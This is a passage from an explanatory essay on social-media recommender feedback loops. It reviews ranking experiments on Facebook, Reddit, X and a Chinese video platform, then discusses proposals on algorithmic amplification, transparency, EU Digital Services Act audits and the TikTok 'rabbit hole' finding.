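Stray later led a field experiment on something like this scale. Thorburn was one of his many co-authors, though Bengani was not. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, recruited 9,386 Americans who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a desktop computer and installed a browser extension. From September 2024 to February 2025, around the presidential election, the extension could reorder, remove or add posts on all three platforms. A control group kept its ordinary feeds. Everyone else got one of five new ranking algorithms, or "rankers", three of which came from a competition among researchers:

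- *Uprank Bridging* moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* also moved down insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced political posts with surprising ones, such as a conservative praising a Democrat.
- *Diverse Approval*, which Thorburn helped to build, replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
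- *Add News* inserted stories from 95 reliable outlets of varied politics.

Together the rankers reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The average gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, from around 40. Only *Add News* (0.044) and *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* (0.042) had significant effects on their own. The researchers found no significant effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other party, support for partisan violence, or beliefs about how far the other side supports violence. General trust in other people rose slightly, but people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

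These results don't conflict with Meta's experiment on like-minded sources, which was not precise enough to rule out an effect this small.

The challenge matches the 2023 proposal in some ways and not in others:

| | Proposed in 2023 | Prosocial Ranking Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Measures | One score for extremity and a survey on the same subject | Five different ideas of better content, and surveys on several outcomes |
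| Clicks to feeds | Add artificial viewing and record the recommendations | Not tested |
| Feeds to minds | Change feeds and survey people before and after | Tested, with a control group |
| Minds to clicks | See whether people with changed views choose differently | Not tested |
| Duration | About six months | Six months, but only about three to four of new rankings before the last survey |
| Direction | Perhaps only towards less extreme feeds | Only towards feeds meant to be better |

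Stray, Baker and colleagues had data on what people did, but they don't report a test of whether changing people's views changes what they click on. Their extension recorded 84 million likes, shares and other actions, and they report how the rankers changed total activity and time spent. People spent 0.32 minutes a day more on X, for example, and 0.37 minutes less on Facebook. But a new feed can change how long people stay without first changing their minds. The researchers leave engagement with toxic and political posts to a companion study, and they rely on other researchers' experiments to argue that less polarised people like and share less polarising material.

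The small effect doesn't show that loops are weak, either. The extension re-sorted or replaced posts after the platform had chosen them, so if someone's views softened and they clicked differently, the platform's response reached them only through the new ranker. The experiment therefore estimates how feeds affect people's views while partly disabling the effect of their clicks on their feeds. Stray, Baker and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform changed everyone's feed, since friends and professional creators would adapt as well. That is plausible, but an experiment on scattered individuals can't test it.

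### Switching X's algorithm on and off

One recent experiment did add exposure, and could do so ethically because X already offered everyone the choice. In the summer of 2023, users could read either an algorithmic feed ("For you") or a chronological one ("Following"). In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users to stick to a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Roughly a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could study the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

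Switching the algorithm on moved users' views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to think well of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, than users who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Neither switch changed affective polarisation or party allegiance.

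The likely explanation is the accounts that people follow. X's algorithm showed more conservative posts and more posts from political activists than the chronological feed did, and fewer from news organisations. Among people who had switched the algorithm on, 11.7% followed at least one of the conservative accounts that the researchers tracked, compared with 8.0% of those who had not. In a smaller group who had installed a browser extension, the chronological feeds of users who had switched the algorithm on contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of users who had stayed off it. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the same accounts.

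Part of this is a loop, because the feed changed whom people followed, and that changed the feed. But the result would look the same if the algorithm had given people one push and the effect had lasted. Suppose a woman switches on the algorithm, follows three activists in the first week and never follows another. Her feed stays more conservative for years, and perhaps her opinions do too, although nothing is amplifying the change. In a loop that strengthens itself, those three activists would change her views, and that would lead her to follow more activists in the fifth week. With one survey before and one after, Gauthier and colleagues can't tell which of these happened. They also can't tell whether following activists changed people's views or the reverse.

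The evidence that the effect lasts is also indirect. The researchers compared two groups of people who had already chosen different feeds, and nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. The researchers acknowledge that the groups may differ in unmeasured ways, such as a desire for control. Still, if the difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off is real, it supports the worry about experiments that only remove content.

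Trilling suggests taking many more measurements, even from fewer people, which would help. Standard causal methods forbid circular diagrams, but they can handle a loop whose steps happen at different times. If Monday's feed affects Tuesday's opinion, which affects Wednesday's clicks, the diagram has no circle. Trilling therefore goes too far in saying that loops rule these methods out. Researchers can test each step with an ordinary experiment, as the 2023 proposal would have done.

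### Loops that need no change of mind

Two other experiments let the whole system respond to people's choices, but neither tested whether people changed their minds. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2026), D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues asked 1,534 Americans to choose from ranked lists of ten news articles on gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change. For each topic, participants stated their position once, then clicked on one article and said whether they would like or share it. Their choices changed the ranking for later participants.

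Under one set of rules, everyone shared the same ranking and each click added 1 to an article's popularity. Under the other, left-wing, centrist and right-wing participants had separate rankings, and a click followed by a like or share added 101. The researchers ran 24 separate rankings, each with about 250 participants. Under the second set of rules, left-wing and right-wing participants clicked about 20% more often on extreme articles from their own side, mostly in place of centrist ones.

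This could happen without anyone changing their mind. In an earlier round, participants with extreme views had said they would like or share about half of what they read, compared with 30% to 40% for others. Under the second set of rules, their favourites rose up the list, so moderates on the same side clicked on them partly because they were near the top. The loop ran from one person to the next, since each participant saw each topic only once. In simulations it levelled off after 200 to 300 people, as expected from the saturation argument. Because the rankings updated under both sets of rules, the experiment compares two loops and can't show how much the loop itself added. D'Ignazi and colleagues also changed personalisation and the reward for liking at the same time, and only their simulations separate the effects of these two changes.

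In the other experiment, one of China's largest short-video platforms spent a week in 2022 encouraging users to go to bed. It recruited 28 celebrities to record short reminders that it was late, and boosted these videos in the rankings between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. The boost stopped once a user had received one reminder, so it affected at most about one in 400 of a typical user's daily recommendations. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. Late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign and was still 3.6% higher eight weeks later.

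Luo and colleagues think the reminders revealed a taste for celebrity entertainment that the recommender had underestimated. In their account, people watched the celebrities, the recommender adjusted, and better-matched feeds kept viewers up. In support, they show that recommendations shifted most towards the kinds of video that celebrity fans already tended to see. Use of live streams, which the campaign did not target, didn't change.

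The details fit a feedback loop less well. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of celebrity videos in recommendations rose by only 0.6% of its previous level, while the share of gaming videos rose by 3.9%. The researchers also can't fully rule out that the campaign made people fonder of the platform, in which case the recommender was responding to a change in its users. But some kind of loop between behaviour and recommendations seems the best explanation for an effect that lasted two months after the campaign ended.

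This is awkward for the 2023 framework, which says that a loop is of interest only if it changes what people think. An improved feed may keep someone awake until four in the morning without changing his opinions. Stray and colleagues could reply that "what is thought" includes preferences, and that these may have changed. But nobody asked users whether they had, and the explanation that Luo and colleagues favour requires only that the recommender became better at serving users' existing tastes.

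The framework needs a fourth link, running directly from what people see to what they engage with. In the weak example, suppose each extra attack in Rosa's feed also makes her watch half a clip more just because it is there. Each extra clip she watches now leads to 0.8 × (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.44 more on the next trip round the loop, so her ten extra clips become about 18. They would become about 17 even if her opinion never changed. A researcher who saw her feed and her viewing grow more one-sided together could easily conclude that the clips were persuading her, though persuasion accounted for only about one of the 18 extra clips.

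The measure of engagement in the 2023 proposal would avoid this mistake. It tracks how likely Rosa is to watch an attack that the platform offers her, so her score would not rise just because the platform offered more attacks. But it would miss the seven extra clips she watches without any change of mind, so researchers who care about sleep or lost time would also need to record her total viewing.

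## What did the authors propose for auditing and regulating recommenders?

Stray and colleagues ended their feedback-loop article by proposing a research design, but they did not include a programme for regulators. Their policy proposals are in three companion articles, also for Tech Policy Press. Two came out in 2022, one about the word "amplification" in law and one about transparency. The third, about measuring amplification, came out eleven days after the feedback-loop article.

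### "Amplification" in court

By 2022, lawmakers in the United States and Europe had proposed several laws about content that platforms "amplify". In *What Will “Amplification” Mean in Court?*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022) objected that none of the drafts defined the word precisely. They found three common meanings and asked how a judge with access to a platform's internal data would apply each one to content such as a defamatory post.

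Some people use "amplification" to mean that a post reached more users than it would have under a different design. This is easiest to measure on Twitter, which kept 1% of users on the chronological timeline when it introduced an algorithmic one in 2016. Huszár and colleagues later compared the reach of politicians' tweets in the two groups, but the result depended on whether politicians were measured individually or by party. Individual politicians' amplification was not associated with their party, but the totals for whole parties could still differ.

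On most platforms the judge would have no such control group. A chronological list of every new song on Spotify would be useless, and on Facebook somebody would have to decide whether the list should include posts that a user's friends have commented on. Date order isn't neutral either, since it favors accounts that post constantly. The judge would also have to choose between counting views, clicks and shares, and set a threshold, such as 10% more viewers than under the alternative.

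Other people seem to use "amplification" to mean only that the platform distributed the post. One American bill, the Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act, referred to making some information more prominent "with respect to other information". Every ranking does that, because a page has limited room. A law against amplifying a type of content in this sense would nearly ban the content, and might deter platforms from circulating accurate reports about it.

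The third meaning is that users saw something they didn't ask for, or couldn't tell why they saw it. Another bill would have exempted platforms that sorted posts in an obvious way, such as by date or alphabetically, or that showed what a user "specifically searches for". If a user searches for "politics" and gets conspiracy theories about politicians, a judge would struggle to decide whether the user asked for them. People also use news recommenders partly to find stories they wouldn't have known to ask for.

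The authors suggested that lawmakers say which of these problems they want to solve:

| Goal | Plainer wording | Policy options |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the spread of harmful content | The harm outweighs certain speech rights, and the post reached a stated number of people, or a stated percentage more than under another system | "Circuit breakers" that slow sharing, extra moderation for posts that spread beyond a set limit, or liability for people who spread harmful posts widely |
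| Give users control | The user did not ask for the post, or could not control whether it appeared | A chronological option, ranking software from other companies, or control over personal data |
| Explain the feed | The user does not understand why the post appeared, or the platform does not disclose the reasons | Required explanations, advertising transparency, or a regulator that sets standards |

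These wordings make it easier to see what a law would do, though the first leaves open the hardest question of which harms outweigh speech rights. Stray and colleagues said they were not lawyers and left the constitutional question to others.

Bengani, Stray and Thorburn quoted Daphne Keller, a former associate general counsel at Google. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Amplification and Its Discontents*, she argues that American courts treat a law that makes speech harder to find as strictly as one that bans it. The Supreme Court took this view in *U.S. v. Playboy*, when it struck down a law requiring cable operators to limit access to a pornographic channel. In *Smith v. California*, it rejected strict liability for booksellers who stocked obscene books, because booksellers afraid of liability would also stop selling lawful ones. Keller expects platforms likewise to demote lawful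 posts to be safe.

If platforms can reliably recognise illegal posts, Keller argues, the law might as well require platforms to delete them. If they can't, a law requiring demotion will push down lawful posts too, so it isn't the mild alternative to deletion that some people take it for. She has more hope for privacy and competition law, and for rules that apply regardless of a post's message, such as circuit breakers for anything that spreads very fast.

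Keller's dilemma works well for defamation but less well for harm that comes from repetition. Nobody needs to delete a video about dieting, but a thousand in a row may harm a teenager who would have been unaffected by one. A rule against long runs of similar videos might satisfy her test if it covered every subject, but probably not if it covered only dieting.

### Measuring amplification

A year later the authors tried to rescue the first meaning for research. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *Making Amplification Measurable*, set five requirements for a useful measure:

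1. It defines the content and explains how researchers identified it.
2. It names the baseline algorithm.
3. It counts impressions, meaning the number of times people saw the content. Likes and shares say more about users than about the algorithm.
4. It separates the algorithm's effect from that of users' behaviour.
5. It states the period it covers.

They called the result "relative algorithmic amplification", which is the change in how widely content is distributed under one algorithm compared with another, holding user behaviour constant.

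Suppose clips attacking Rosa's council get 300 impressions per 1,000 users under algorithm A, 200 under B and 400 under C (these figures are invented). A's amplification of the clips is 300/200 = 1.5 relative to B and 300/400 = 0.75 relative to C. Lawyers for the council and the platform could both truthfully say, respectively, that A increases the clips' impressions by half and that it cuts them by a quarter. Stray and colleagues accept this because they think no baseline is neutral, and they recommend comparing several algorithms.

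The fourth requirement is harder to reconcile with their other work, because the measure holds behaviour constant, whereas behaviour changes in a feedback loop. The authors chose this approach because platforms and regulators have more control over algorithms than over people. But holding behaviour constant can hide most of a feedback loop's effects.

In both loops from the earlier calculation, Rosa's neighbours lead her to watch ten extra attacks a week. Her feed hardly affects her opinion or her choices in the weak loop, but it affects both a good deal in the strong loop. Each extra attack she watches adds 0.8 to her feed under algorithm A and 0.4 under algorithm B.

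| | Extra attacks in feed under A | Extra attacks in feed under B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing held at ten extra clips | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Weak loop, once settled | 8.3 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Strong loop, once settled | 28.6 | 6.3 | 4.6 |

An auditor who held Rosa's viewing constant would report a ratio of 2 in both cases, which is about right for the weak loop but less than half the eventual ratio for the strong one.

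The measure covers the algorithm's part in the first link, from clicks to feeds. An audit that used only this measure would miss any change in Rosa's opinion, any extra viewing that followed, and any new clips campaigners made because the old ones did well. It could even misjudge the first link. For example, one algorithm might put four attacks in everybody's feed, while another adds 0.8 for each attack a user watches. If the auditor tests both with a user who watches five, each feed contains four attacks and the ratio is 1, although only the second algorithm responds to clicks. The auditor would have to repeat the test with users who watch different numbers of attacks.

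Stray and colleagues added the fifth requirement because users and publishers change their behaviour when an algorithm changes. In some experiments, users took three to six months to adapt to a new algorithm. When Facebook reduced the visibility of sensational posts about health and politics, some publishers turned to sensational posts about crime. The authors use the term "equilibrium effect" for the result after everyone has adjusted.

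But a figure that includes everyone's adjustments doesn't hold behaviour constant, so one number can't both meet the definition and describe the long run. For example, Twitter's control and treatment groups had probably come to follow different accounts after years on different timelines, and a comparison between them would include that difference. Auditors would do better to report two figures, one with behaviour fixed and one after people have adapted. In the strong loop these would be 2 and 4.6, and the gap would indicate that something beyond the ranking formula mattered.

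The second figure is hard to measure. Users who try a new algorithm still interact with people on the old one, so each group affects the other. The authors suggest changing the algorithm in one country at a time and keeping long-term control groups, though they doubt either would give a perfect answer.

### Four kinds of transparency

Whoever does the measuring needs information that platforms hold. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022), in *A Menu of Recommender Transparency Options*, divided what a platform could disclose into four kinds:

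- *Documentation* explains the system in words. It may tell one user why a post appeared, or tell the public which types of content the platform promotes and demotes.
- *Data* records what people saw and how they responded, ideally over time and with enough protection for their privacy.
- *Code* includes the ranking software.
- *Research* includes the platform's own studies, collaborations with academics, and audits.

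Code explains little by itself, although it sounds the most revealing. A large recommender combines many models trained on different data, and what it shows depends on what users do. If a platform published a formula that gave a share eight times the weight of a like, nobody could tell from that alone how many attacks on the council Rosa would see. That also depends on how many attacks people post, who shares them and what she has watched. Publishing the code might also help spammers.

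Data would answer many of these questions, but logs alone can't show what caused what. In a talk the same year, *Three Challenges for Recommender Regulation*, Stray (2022) said that collaborations letting outside researchers run experiments were probably the only way to get reliable answers about cause. He illustrated the need for experiments with an Instagram test. Teenagers had said in focus groups that like counts made them anxious, but when Facebook, which owned Instagram, tried hiding the counts, overall well-being did not measurably change. The public learned the result from leaked company documents.

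The authors therefore wanted outside researchers to be able to design experiments on the platforms themselves. The browser extensions that Stray later used can rearrange a feed, but they can't change how the platform learns from clicks.

### What European law now requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act puts some of these options into law. The European Commission enforces the Act's strictest rules, which apply to services that reach about 10% of the EU's population each month. According to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the list of these services in August 2026.

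These services must explain the "main parameters" of their recommenders, assess the risks they create, reduce those risks and pay for independent audits. In August 2022 the authors knew of no good example of a completed recommender audit, and they noted that the Act did not specify how auditors should judge effects on something like civic discourse. Audits now appear every year, but they have not settled how to judge such effects. In the first round, platforms interpreted the definitions about recommenders very differently, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), a guide for European policymakers. The reports are also long and legalistic. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, describe an AI research tool that Tech Policy Press built to help people search them.

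Access to data has come slowly. The rules that let approved researchers request internal data, including data about recommendations, took effect on 29 October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Qualified researchers now have free rein to request access to data* (2025). The following May, regulators were still meeting platforms to help launch the first requests, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). In July the Commission accepted X's plan for meeting its transparency and researcher-access duties and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026). Even when the system works, it provides less than the authors wanted, because it gives researchers access to data but doesn't let them change anyone's feed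 to see what happens.

Regulators also still use one of the old metaphors. On 6 November 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the Act through the "rabbit hole effect" of its recommender. In the announcement, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the Commission gives the phrase a fairly clear meaning. The more a user interacts with a type of content, the more similar content TikTok recommends, and long runs of videos about sadness, isolation or body image can damage mental health. The first claim is about the link from clicks to feeds, and the second is about a media effect. The Commission does not say that sadder users then choose sadder videos, which would complete the loop, or that the videos become more extreme.

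The officials' methods support the authors' view of code. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that they obtained internal documents and data and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. One official said they hadn't needed the exact algorithm. The officials concluded that TikTok's attempts to vary the feed did not work, and that tapping "not interested" stopped helping after a while. The Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them, which also makes it hard for outsiders to judge the evidence. TikTok can still contest the findings. If the Commission confirms them, it could fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue.

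TikTok's own risk assessment shows that a platform can appear to comply while measuring little. Its main safeguard, "dispersion", is supposed to prevent long runs of similar videos, even when the videos break no rules. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, points out that TikTok supported its "Medium" rating for the remaining risk with figures on videos it had removed for rule violations. Those figures don't measure whether users still see one permitted video after another on the same theme. TikTok also reported how many people used its safety tools, but not whether the tools helped them.

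### Acting before the science is settled

The Act requires TikTok to assess risks carefully and reduce them, and the Commission says TikTok did neither adequately. The Commission does not have to prove that the company's recommender made anyone ill.

There is a good argument for putting the burden of proof on platforms, because they control many of the experiments that would show what their recommenders do. If regulators had to wait for proof, a company could postpone regulation by not running those experiments. Matias and Wright (2022), in *Impact Assessment of Human-Algorithm Feedback Loops*, note that companies already cite scientific disagreement when they resist regulation. Facebook's Nick Clegg, for example, argued that the company bore less responsibility because its predictable algorithms were responding to unpredictable people.

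In the strong version of Rosa's loop, halving the recommender's response to clicks cut her extra viewing by more than half. Platforms control only one link in the feedback-loop model, but this result suggests that changing that link can have a large effect, so the model may support Clegg less than it seems to.

Acting early can also do harm. In 2012 Instagram responded to advocacy groups by restricting searches for material that promoted self-harm and eating disorders. According to Matias and Wright, the people promoting this material adapted and became more popular. This risk is a reason to test a new rule as it comes in and to make it easy to reverse, but a weak reason to wait, because the existing recommenders are also interventions and nobody has properly measured their effects.

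Stray and Thorburn, but not Bengani, later helped write *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a proposal that would make such tests routine. It recommends that platforms design recommenders for "long-term user value", meaning what people want for themselves on reflection. Platforms would have to publish the data and weights in their ranking systems, and the measures they use to judge their product teams. By default, children would get feeds designed for their long-term benefit, or unpersonalised feeds if a platform didn't know enough to provide those.

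The demand for weights is a change of emphasis for Stray, who said in his 2022 talk that transparency about code or parameters was unlikely to help. The two positions are compatible if the weights are used only to learn about a platform's aims. Knowing that a platform values a comment four times as much as a like is useful for that purpose, but it doesn't show how the ranking affects people.

The group wants platforms to run continuous "holdout" experiments, in which some users go without design changes for at least 12 months. Platforms would publish the combined results, and independent auditors would check them. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* explains why the length matters. If a platform sends fewer annoying notifications, people may use it less at first, and the product team may abandon the change even though users would have been more satisfied months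 later. Most platforms run no holdouts longer than three months, and small platforms may not have enough users to run them.

Unlike relative algorithmic amplification, a year-long holdout lets behaviour change, so it could detect effects that build as the loop runs. It would still miss the effects of a loop that both groups share. If a platform has ranked by engagement for a decade and changes only its notifications for one group, comparing the groups won't reveal what the ranking did. Auditors would also need to ask people what they think, because satisfaction and continued use don't measure belief, and Rosa may be very satisfied with a feed that has led her to despise the council.

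Holdouts also raise an ethical problem when the change is a safety feature. Martin describes an internal TikTok review about Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. He was in a control group of about 10% of users who didn't get changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The changes might not have saved him, but a requirement to keep a control group for 12 months would need exceptions for children and for protections the platform has good reason to think will work, and a rule for ending the experiment early.
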